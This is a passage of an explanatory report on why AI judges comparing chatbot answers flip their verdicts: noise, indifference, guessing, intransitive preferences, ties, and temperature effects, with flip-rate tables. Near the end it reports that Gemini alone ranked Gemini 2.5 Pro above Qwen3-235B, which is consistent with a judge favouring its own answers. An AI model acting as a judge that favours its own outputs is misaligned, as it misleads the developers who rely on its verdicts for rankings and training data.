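# Unstable rankings by AI judges: error, indifference or intransitive preferences

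## What it means for an AI judge's ranking to be unstable

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use these judges when there is no answer key, to decide which of two chatbots gave the more helpful reply, to rank essays, or to choose training examples for the next model. A judge can score one answer at a time, put a whole list in order, or pick the better of two answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls these methods pointwise, listwise and pairwise judging. Pairwise judging matters most to the question of stability because developers use its verdicts to build both rankings and training data.

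An AI judge often reverses its verdict when it is shown the same two answers again or in the other order. This reversal is called a flip. It may mean that the two answers are about equally good, that the judge made a mistake, or that it could not compare them. The judge may also have no single ranking, because its preferences run in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) or because it switches between several rankings. These explanations call for different fixes, but a single flip isn't enough to tell them apart.

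### From verdicts to rankings and training data

A pairwise judge receives a question and two labelled answers, and is told to choose one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early version from the AI company Anthropic, in which the judge saw a prompt, some written principles and two answers labelled (A) and (B). The verdict was the label to which the model gave the higher probability. Newer judges more commonly write out their reasoning before naming a winner. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one verdict from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

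The usual way to turn verdicts on pairs into a ranking is to give each competitor one score, choosing the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies this method to verdicts from a panel of judges that compare chatbot replies and may also declare a tie. Before fitting the scores, its procedure checks that a chain of comparisons links every chatbot to every other, because two groups with no comparisons between them could not be placed on the same scale.

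The same verdicts can train a reward model, which learns to give any answer a numerical score that then guides the training of another model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline. Thirty open-weight language models from twelve families supply candidate answers to each prompt. The current reward model predicts a score for every candidate and estimates its own uncertainty, and a selection rule uses these predictions to pick two candidates. A large language model judges the pair. The pipeline stores the prompt with the winner and the loser, retrains the reward model on everything stored so far and moves on to the next batch. Melikidze and colleagues note that the open models Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on AI-judged answers of this general kind.

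The stored record of a comparison lists only the winner and the loser, not how consistently the judge would pick that winner. If the judge would give the same verdict a thousand times on one pair but split evenly on another, both pairs are recorded the same way, and the reward model trains on them alike.

### A chooser described by probabilities

Economists and psychologists have long studied this problem in people, who often choose differently when offered the same options again a few minutes later. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, list possible reasons. A person may be indifferent between the options, be unable to compare them, or have a favourite but occasionally try the other. She may also make mistakes, or her tastes may change or her attention wander. Economists who study stochastic choice therefore describe a person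 by the probability that she chooses each option, then look for what could have produced those probabilities.

A judge's choice probability, written P(A,B), is the long-run share of runs in which it picks answer A over answer B. If ties are not allowed, P(B,A) = 1 − P(A,B). A judge can lean clearly towards one answer and still flip often. If P(A,B) = 0.73, two independent runs on the pair disagree with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, make the general point that variability does not by itself indicate irrational choice. But it does call for a standard for how lopsided the probabilities must be before anyone may attribute a preference to the judge.

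Researchers obtain choice probabilities either by counting repeated verdicts or by reading them directly from the model. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used counting. They had language models choose between gambles under ten random seeds and in both orders of presentation, which gave twenty verdicts per pair for each wording of the question. Direct reading is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, numeral or fragment of a word) before it produces one. Wasson and colleagues asked models to answer only "1" or "2", read off the probabilities of those two numerals and rescaled them to add up to one. This method gets the choice probability from a single query, whereas counting only approximates it. However, the probabilities are read before the model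 writes any reasoning, so they may not describe a judge that deliberates first.

P(A,B), the probability that a judge prefers A to B, depends on the judge's set-up. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a trial as a random mapping from the question, the two answers, the prompt template and the judge's settings to an output. The settings include the order of the answers and the temperature, which controls how sharply a model favours its likeliest next token. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 and measured the choice probabilities at each setting. When the verdict is a single token, the effect can be calculated. A choice probability of 0.73 at temperature 1 becomes 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. Near zero, the judge gives the likelier verdict nearly every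 time, so verdicts rarely flip between repeat runs, even though the answers haven't changed. Swapping the order of the answers can still flip the verdict, because it changes the input, so P(A,B) should give both orders equal weight unless the effect of order is being studied.

### One score per answer

The most common model of these probabilities goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, r, and sets

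P(A,B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing. The score difference can also be calculated from the probabilities: r_A − r_B = ln[P(A,B) / P(B,A)]. If A beats B in 73 runs of 100 and B beats C in 88, the scores lie about 1 and 2 apart, and the model predicts, without a direct comparison, that A will beat C in 95 runs of 100.

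The difference r_A − r_B is one version of the quality gap, which is the difference in underlying quality between two answers on a scale taken from a model or from human ratings. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured the gap using teachers' comparisons of which school texts students would understand more easily, and using grades from 1 to 6 for a set of student essays. A judge's own scores may not agree with these human scales. If two texts are far apart on the teachers' scale but close on the judge's, a flip that looks like an error on the human scale is expected from the judge's scores.

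Reward models use the same formula. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a language model with a small added output layer gives each answer a single score, and training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the stored pairs. The loss is about 0.05 when the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores it 3 points below. Anyone who trains a reward model this way assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, whether or not they have checked.

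### Why one pair cannot settle the question

If a judge picks answer A over answer B in exactly half of a very large number of runs, the Bradley–Terry explanation is that the two answers have equal scores, since σ(0) = 0.5.

But the judge may simply be guessing. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, add a guessing rate α to the formula, the share of runs in which the judge picks at random regardless of quality:

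P(A,B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(r_A − r_B).

With α = 1, the result is 0.5 for any two answers, however unequal. A judge that always picks the first answer shown also gives 0.5 when both orders count equally. Brocai and Becker found that the small model Gemma-3-4B behaved almost this way. On the school texts, it kept its verdict after a swap in only 22% of pairs, and when its verdict changed, it almost always favoured the text shown first.

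A judge can also split its runs evenly through a mixture of orderings, in which it draws one of several complete, transitive rankings on each run and follows it. If half the draws put A above B and half put B above A, A wins 50% of the runs, even though every run follows a definite ranking. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes the human counterpart. If option A has a 60% share, everyone may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B.

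If a judge habitually picks the first answer, recording the two orders separately reveals it, because A wins every time in one order and never in the other. No similar check separates the remaining explanations. Equal scores, pure guessing and opposed orderings all make successive runs behave like tosses of a fair coin, so another thousand runs on the same pair would only confirm the 50%. Uneven splits can be ambiguous too. A choice probability of 0.77 fits both a judge that sees a gap of 1.2 and never guesses, and one that sees a gap of 3 and guesses in 40% of runs. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises the related concern that forcing people to choose between two options can hide indifference or inner conflict.

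Further evidence has to come from comparisons with other answers, such as a third answer, C. If A and B have equal scores, they must beat C equally often. A judge that guesses on everything also splits evenly on C. A judge that mixes orderings can produce rates that no single score per answer allows. For example, if it ranks the answers A, C, B in half its runs and B, A, C in the other half, it splits evenly on A against B and always picks A over C, but picks B over C only half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid, however, attribute the same three rates to indecisiveness, in a chooser who is sure that A is better than C but has no ranking of B against either. If the two orderings differ only in the places of A and B, with C last in both, then C provides no further evidence, since A and B both beat it every time.

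### Three conditions on three answers

With three answers the choice probabilities start to constrain one another, and different models impose different constraints.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½. When this holds for every triple, the judge's majority verdicts follow a ranking, however narrow the majorities.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter. Under the same conditions, it requires P(A,C) to be no smaller than either P(A,B) or P(B,C). The Bradley–Terry model always meets this requirement because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Neither of those gaps is negative, so the sum is at least as wide as either, and a wider gap means a more lopsided choice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that JEV, an AI model for pairwise comparison, met the weak condition in 98.37% of ordered triples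 but the strong one in only 80.21%, which suggests that its verdicts are more reliable about which text is ahead than about how far ahead it is.

The triangle inequality belongs to mixtures of orderings:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1, for any three answers in any order.

To prove the inequality, we score each ranking by adding 1 if A is above B, adding 1 if B is above C, and subtracting 1 if A is above C. The score could reach 2 only if A were above B and B above C but A were not above C, which is impossible in a ranking. So the score is at most 1 in every run, and so is the average over runs. Psychologists apply the same test to people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used up to fifteen choices on each pair of five items to check whether the percentages satisfied the inequality.

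The table applies all three conditions to five possible sets of choice probabilities for answers A, B and C.

| Pattern | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | holds | holds | 0.66, holds |
| Mixed tastes | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | holds | fails | 0.81, holds |
| Hard comparison | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | holds | fails | 1.20, fails |
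| Mild cycle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | fails | 0.80, holds |
| Sharp cycle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | fails | fails | 1.70, fails |

The single-score rates come from Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2 and 0, and they pass everything.

Si takes the mixed tastes from an experiment on people's snack choices, with KitKat as A, M&M's as B and fruit snacks as C. KitKat beats M&M's far more often than it beats the fruit snacks, which one shared scale cannot explain. Si shows that a divided population would produce exactly these three rates if 39% of people ranked the fruit snacks first, everyone else ranked KitKat first, and each person always chose according to their own ranking.

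No mixture of rankings can produce the hard comparison, which is also Si's example. If A beats B in 90% of runs and B beats C in 90%, both results must occur together in at least 80% of runs, and A ranks above C in all of those. The example's 60% rate for A over C is therefore too low. Si explains it with a chooser who ranks the options A, B, C but has particular trouble comparing A with C, so the randomness depends on the pair and not only on the gap between the options.

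The mild cycle, an example from Wasson and colleagues, gives the opposite result. The majority verdicts run in a circle, so no single ranking fits them, but a mixture of rankings reproduces the rates: A, B, C in 40% of runs, and B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A in 20% each. A judge can therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality without satisfying the other. Only the sharp cycle fits neither a single ranking nor any mixture of rankings. This is the pattern to expect from a judge that has cyclic preferences and seldom departs from them.

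Violating the triangle inequality is more informative than satisfying it. The single-score judge satisfies it too, so satisfying it is no evidence of several orderings. The inequality is also a weaker test for larger sets of answers. If choice probabilities for up to five answers satisfy it in every triple, they always fit some mixture of strict rankings, but larger sets need further conditions. Si constructs a case with seven options that satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity but fits no such mixture. Researchers often estimate the rates from a limited number of runs, so small violations can be sampling error, and checking the inequality requires a statistical test.

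### Two meanings of "random utility model"

The literature uses the term "random utility model" for two of these ideas. Chawla and colleagues use it for a model that gives each answer a fixed score and adds random noise, drawn independently for each answer from the same distribution. Every such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so they treat large violations of that condition as evidence against all models of this kind. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) stresses that the guarantee depends on the noise being both independent and identically distributed. Wasson and colleagues instead call any mixture of orderings a general random utility model, and Si likewise defines random utility as a probability distribution over strict rankings.

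A judge that draws from the four orderings behind the mild cycle doesn't fit random utility in the narrow sense but does in the broad one. To avoid confusion, this report uses "single-score model" for the narrow sense, in which each answer has a fixed score plus independent, identically distributed noise, and "mixture of orderings" for the broad sense. Bradley–Terry is the best-known single-score model. Every single-score model is also a mixture of orderings, because each draw of the noise puts the answers in some order, but many mixtures can't be produced by adding such noise to a single set of scores.

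## The view that unstable verdicts mark answers of nearly equal quality

If a judge picks answer A in one run and answer B in the next, the two answers may be nearly equal in quality. On this view, the judge has a single scale of quality but places answers on it imperfectly. It can still recognize wide gaps in quality, so flips should become rarer as the gap grows, and each flip suggests that the answers are close. The imperfection could be noise in the judge's perception of quality, as in Thurstone's classic theory, or an inability to detect small differences, as in Luce's.

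### Noise as a measure of distance

The noise theory dates from the 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that people comparing the same two specimens of handwriting give different verdicts on different occasions. He concluded that a specimen's perceived excellence varies around a most common value, which he took as its place on the scale. He called the size of this variation the discriminal dispersion. On each occasion the observer picks whichever specimen seems better, so the worse one wins whenever the fluctuations favor it by more than the gap between their places on the scale.

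In the simplest case, all specimens have the same dispersion and the impression of one has no effect on the impression of the other. The gap, measured in units of that dispersion, is then

S_A − S_B = √2 · x(A,B),

where x(A,B) converts the share of verdicts for A into standard deviations on the normal curve. An even split gives a gap of 0. A share of 73% gives a gap of 0.87, and a share of 95% gives 2.33. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one and gives much the same picture in different units.

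In this theory, flips make it possible to measure how far apart two answers are in quality. A judge that never flipped would reveal only the order of the answers. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, give the example of a person who always takes six cents over five and always takes 50,000 cents over nothing. Both choice probabilities are 1, so if equal probabilities meant equal gaps in value, one cent would be worth as much to this person as 500 dollars.

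However, the split in a judge's verdicts measures the quality gap only relative to the noise in its judgments. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion paper by Thurstone, describes three specimens of increasing ambiguity, with dispersions in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The second specimen lies 1 unit above the first, and the third lies 1.5 units above the second. The second beats the first in 71% of comparisons, and the third beats the second equally often, although the gap between them is 50% larger. AI judges may have the same problem if, for example, their assessments of long proofs vary more than their assessments of short replies. Halving a judge's temperature can also double the Bradley–Terry gap without any change in the answers.

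The scale also depends on the judge's own criteria. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that his method needs no objective standard of correctness, because it uses the proportion of similar judgments, not of correct ones. If an AI judge rewarded only length, its verdicts would split evenly between two answers of equal length, even if one of them were false.

### Differences too small to notice

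*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) developed a theory of preference in which differences below a certain size go unnoticed. The standard illustration is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, up to five cubes in the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so someone who likes one cube better than five is indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefers the first to the last.

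The same thing can happen with three answers. Suppose A has a score of 1.2, B has 0.6 and C has 0, and the judge detects only differences larger than 1.

| Comparison | Score difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | tie |
| B and C | 0.6 | tie |
| A and C | 1.2 | A wins |

The judge here makes no random errors and has one fixed score for each answer. Its verdicts would contradict one another only if a tie meant that two answers were exactly equal. Any sensible judge that can't detect small differences in quality will produce verdicts like these when it compares enough similarly good answers.

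A threshold can't explain every inconsistency, though. If A beats B and B beats C, both differences are larger than 1, so A is more than 2 points above C and must beat it. Cycles are therefore impossible. A fourth answer also couldn't tie with both A and C, because it would have to lie within 1 point of each. These restrictions make the theory testable for any judge that is allowed to declare ties.

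A tie in one comparison is also not enough to show indifference in the strict sense. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a version of Luce's threshold in which two options count as indifferent only if they are indistinguishable from each other and from the same third options. A and B fail this condition because the judge can tell C from A but not from B.

The two theories predict different win rates when the judge has to pick a winner. Suppose a threshold judge picks at random whenever the difference in quality is below its threshold. With the scores above, A beats B in 50% of runs, B beats C in 50%, and A beats C in all of them. The Bradley–Terry model with the same scores gives about 65%, 65% and 77%. Enough repeat runs will therefore reveal that A is slightly better than B if the judge is noisy, but not if it has a strict threshold.

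The coin-tossing judge also violates strong stochastic transitivity. B beats A half the time and A always beats C, so the condition requires B to always beat C, but B wins only half the time. A threshold judge is therefore not a single-score model in the narrow sense, even though it gives each answer one score. A mixture of orderings, or an inability to compare B with the others, can produce the same three rates, so the rates alone can't establish that the answers are close.

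### Ties that fail to chain

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in AI judges' verdicts. They collected various chatbots' answers to questions from two standard test sets, MT-Bench and ArenaHard, and let the judges declare ties. They counted two kinds of violation among three answers. In a circular violation, A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C or ties with it. In the other kind, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie.

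According to Wang and colleagues, most of the violations were inconsistent ties, in which the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. That favours the near-equality view, because a threshold judge can produce inconsistent ties but not a circular violation of either form. Wang and colleagues describe both kinds as breaches of rational preference, but Luce's theory offers a milder explanation for the inconsistent ties.

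Wang and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, so not every tie in these data was a verdict of "equal". A preference for the first answer can therefore act as a threshold. Suppose a judge scores A, B and C correctly at 1.2, 0.6 and 0 but then adds 1 point to whichever answer comes first. The first answer always wins between A and B and between B and C, so both pairs are recorded as ties. A beats C in both orders, since 1.2 is more than 0 + 1. This is the pattern in the table above.

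In this example, a flip after a swap shows only that the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus. For a judge that favours the first answer as heavily as Gemma-3-4B did, the bonus may exceed nearly every gap the judge can detect.

Wang and colleagues measured violations as the share of sets of four or five answers that contained at least one inconsistent triple. Larger sets give higher rates, because four answers contain four triples and five answers contain ten. Their remedy, TrustJudge, adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both orders and takes the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning and B a 20% chance in one order, and 40% and 50% in the other. The usual procedure records a tie because the two verdicts disagree, but TrustJudge picks A, which totals 1.1 to B's 0.7.

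The table gives the share of sets with a violation before and after the remedy.

| Judge | Four answers, before | Four answers, after | Five answers, before | Five answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% | 8.07% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

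Breaking ties at random would produce much of this improvement. In one kind of failed chain, A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. Breaking the two ties by coin toss would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, so coin tosses could remove up to three-quarters of the violations on average. They would probably remove fewer, because they would also create new cycles among answers that had all tied with one another. TrustJudge removed between 73% and 81% of the violations in sets of four. The judges' probabilities thus seem to contain some information about which of two tied answers is better, but less than the fall in violations suggests.

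Agreement with the human-reviewed reference verdicts also rose, from 72.06% to 78.91% for the smallest judge and from 80.42% to 81.61% for Llama-3.1-70B. This evidence has a similar weakness, because a tie always counts as wrong when the reference names a winner. Even picking a winner by coin toss in those cases would improve the score.

Differences between judges pose a harder problem for the near-equality view. Llama-3.2-3B produced violations in more than four times as many sets of four as Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, had a violation rate of 44.61%, against 20.26% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model's training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Thurstone's and Luce's theories can account for these results if weaker judges have more noise or a higher threshold.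 But then a flip shows only that a particular judge can't separate two answers, and if the judge is poor, the answers might differ widely in quality.

### When everything counts as indifference

An old objection applies to this flexibility. Davidson and Marschak list several ways to treat a person who reverses a choice. An analyst can attribute the reversal to error, or argue that the options weren't the same on both occasions, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. The analyst can also count every reversal as indifference, and every cycle as indifference among all the options in it. They warned that in practice this last approach "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

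Suppose a judge compares ten answers and reverses its verdict once on each pair of neighbours in the ranking. If every reversal means the two answers are equal, and equality is transitive, then all ten answers are equal, even if the judge always prefers the first to the tenth. Luce's theory avoids this conclusion by allowing A to tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. But the view becomes untestable if the analyst can also treat any inconvenient verdict, including one that forms part of a cycle, as a tie.

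The difficulty is worse for AI judges because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible verdict. Ok and Tserenjigmid define choices as induced by indifference when a person chooses an option with positive probability exactly if it is among the best available. Anyone who sometimes picks each option from every set meets this definition trivially, so an AI judge would count as indifferent among all answers. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that someone who picks one option over another 99% of the time more plausibly has a strict preference, with occasional mistakes or changes of mood. They therefore regard their definition as a necessary condition for indifference, not as proof of it.

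Davidson and Marschak themselves reserved "indifferent" for a choice probability of exactly one half. This keeps indifference from extending to clearly unequal answers, but it is so strict that a judge who chooses one answer with probability 0.51 already prefers it. Anyone who wants to call answers "nearly equal" must still decide how close to one half the probability has to be.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, accept that indifference may appear everywhere if the analyst doesn't limit it. They therefore require a single ordering, with ties allowed, that fits all of a person's choices at once. If two options tie, the person must treat them alike in every other choice.

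Dohmen and Gerasimou tested this idea on 308 people in Britain and Germany, who chose among lotteries with small cash prizes. Each participant saw fifteen menus of two to four lotteries, five times each. Participants could put off a choice for a small expected cost, so nobody had to pick between lotteries they found hard to compare. The researchers then pooled the five rounds. If someone chose lottery A three times and lottery B twice from the same menu, both counted as acceptable choices there. They used a computer to search for an ordering that fitted the pooled choices and counted how many exceptions it needed. For example, if a person alternated between A and B when those were the only options but chose only A from a menu of four, the second menu counted as an exception.

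For 80 people, or 26% of the sample, a single ordering fitted all 75 decisions. For 46 of them, the ordering fitted only because it allowed ties. Indifference can therefore explain reversals that would otherwise look irrational. But more than 70% of participants reversed their preferences between menus in ways that no ordering with ties permits. On this test, indifference is far from universal, and the hypothesis that it explains reversals can fail.

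The method would have to change before it could be applied to an AI judge. A single deviation in five rounds creates a tie, and if the same rule were applied to a thousand runs, nearly every pair would tie. Dohmen and Gerasimou mention a refinement that counts an option as acceptable only if its share of the choices passes a threshold. That would keep rare slips from creating ties, but the conclusion would then depend on the threshold.

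Even a perfect fit doesn't rule out other explanations. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, a revised version of the same study, report that 65 of the 80 people also passed their tests for a mixture of orderings. To separate the two explanations, they compared response times, assuming that clear preferences lead to quick decisions. The 15 people who fitted only the single ordering averaged 10.3 seconds per decision, compared with 12.6 seconds for the other 65. This comparison isn't available for an AI judge that answers with a single token.

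### Draws between chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and either picks a winner or declares a draw. The usual rating systems treat the result like that of a chess game, in which a draw is evidence that the players are equally strong. Under the Elo system, a chatbot rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A draw counts as 0.5, so the higher-rated chatbot loses points and its opponent gains them.

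In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this practice. They studied about 106,000 comparisons of text chatbots, 24,000 of chatbots that search the web and 30,000 of models that also handle images. Draws made up 30–40% of the outcomes. They went through the comparisons in date order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating after every outcome and once skipping the update after draws.

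Ignoring the draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Each system's average relative gain in accuracy was between 0.5% and 3.0%, even though the outcomes being predicted still included draws. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The improvement is small, but discarding draws should have made the predictions worse if draws were good evidence of equal ability.

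To study when draws occur, Tang and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions that scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity, meaning their answers were the most objective. Draw rates hardly depended on how close the two chatbots' ratings were. Draws became slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only among the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating differences.

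These results count against reading a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally good, but the two answers may still have been equally good. A strong chatbot and a weak one can both name the capital of France, and a user who then declares a draw has judged the answers correctly. If draws mark answers of nearly equal quality, they should be common on easy questions with a single right answer, and Tang and colleagues found that they are.

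The votes also came from people, so they are only indirect evidence about AI judges. But the distinction between chatbots and their answers applies whoever is judging. If an AI judge's verdicts are used to rank chatbots, a tie on an easy question is weak evidence of which chatbot is stronger. A reward model scores individual answers, so the same tie could be useful for training it.

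## The view that unstable verdicts are the judge's error

On this view, one of the two answers is better, so a judge that picks each of them on different runs must have been wrong at least once. Some pairs may be close, but many flips occur on pairs that a better judge, or the same judge asked in a better way, would have settled.

A verdict can be an error because it departs from the judge's usual verdict, as when a judge picks A in 45 of 50 runs and B in the other five. The usual verdict can also be wrong. Repeat runs reveal the departures, but checking whether the usual verdict is right requires an independent standard, such as human ratings.

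This view is most convincing when its proponents separate the sources of error, because they need different remedies. Averaging over more runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a preference for the first answer shown, a scoring scale that hides differences, or a judge's failure to understand the question.

### A judge that sometimes guesses

The simplest model of an error-prone judge is the Bradley–Terry model with the guessing rate α that Chawla and colleagues add:

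P(A,B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(r_A − r_B).

The guesses don't depend on the quality gap, so P(A,B) never rises above 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the judge picks the worse answer in at least 10% of runs, even if that answer is gibberish.

Guessing narrows the better answer's margin, but as long as α is below 1, that answer still wins more than half the runs. A majority vote over enough runs therefore recovers the ranking by score.

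One pair isn't enough to estimate the guessing rate, but three answers can give a hint of it. Suppose α = 0.2, A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C. A then beats B in 80% of runs, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in 89%. The plain Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the first two rates, would predict 94% for the third. Detecting a shortfall of this size would take a few hundred runs per pair, and other departures from a single-score model could also cause it. Pairs with a very wide score gap offer a more direct test, because a judge that never guesses should almost never change its verdict on them.

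### Repeating an identical comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The questions ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and role-play. GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4o the other, and Yagubyan chose pairs whose answers were of similar, high quality. The judges ran at temperature 1 and could declare a tie.

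On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. For the median pair, only 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 6% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the most common one, but for each judge the figure exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs (28%). On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave in just 44% of runs.

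Yagubyan then drew smaller samples of the verdicts to find how many runs a reliable majority requires. On average, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. The number needed for a given pair depends on how consistently the judge picks the same answer. If it picks A in 80% of runs, a majority of 11 runs favours A about 99% of the time, but if it picks A in 60% of runs, the majority favours A only about 75% of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, even 50 runs fell short of 95%.

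This exercise compared verdicts with the judge's own majority, so 11 runs make a verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 pairs. GPT-4.1-mini favoured a tie in three of these, and the judges chose opposite winners in the other four. If one answer in such a pair was better, one judge's usual verdict was wrong, and further runs wouldn't show which.

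The order of the answers also varied at random from run to run, so the flip rates mix random noise with position effects. A judge that always picked the first answer would reverse itself in about half the runs. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature to zero and ran each comparison ten times, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in the provider's computations. If the order still varied, a preference for one position could also explain them, including those on one pair where GPT-4.1-mini's rate stayed at 50%.

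*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) set the temperature to zero and also kept the order of the answers fixed. Four judges compared answers from ten chatbots with those of a fixed reference chatbot, on questions from the test sets Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times. The flip rates in the table are the chance that two runs on the same pair disagree. On this measure, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* average about 18% at temperature 1.

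| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate on Arena-Hard pairs that ever flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% |

The judges differed mainly in the share of comparisons on which their verdicts ever changed. Gemini, the principal judge in the study, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari points out that this is close to the rate expected if all splits from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, which would be 40.7%. Coin tosses would give about 50%, so Gemini usually favoured one verdict even on these comparisons.

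These figures also limit how much random guessing there can have been. If Gemini had guessed 10% of the time on every pair of answers, all ten runs would have agreed on at most 60% of the comparisons, but they agreed on 87.5%. If the runs were independent and the guessing rate was the same for every pair, that rate was at most about 2.7%. This limit applies only to guesses that vary between runs. A judge that doesn't understand a question may make the same arbitrary choice every time.

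A judge at temperature zero should in principle never flip on an identical input. Ayyagari suggests that the flips come from the cloud servers, which may round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together, send a request through different parts of the model, or run on different hardware. The experiment didn't test these explanations. The servers may also have returned some stored verdicts instead of computing new ones, which would make a judge look steadier than it is.

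If rounding differences cause the flips, they can change the output only where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. But these judges wrote an explanation before their verdict, and a near-tie between two tokens early in the explanation could lead to a different argument and then a different winner. So a flip at temperature zero doesn't necessarily mean the judge found the two answers nearly equal.

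Most of these flips cancelled out over hundreds of questions. Gemini's top one, top three and top five chatbots were the same in all ten re-runs, and no chatbot moved from beating the reference to losing to it. But two Llama models with almost equal win rates swapped places in some re-runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of re-runs.

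Random error would cancel out in this way, but an error that recurs in every run would leave the ranking just as stable. On Arena-Hard, Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Ayyagari notes that this is consistent with a judge favouring its own answers, though the judges may also have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit.

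### Order and wording

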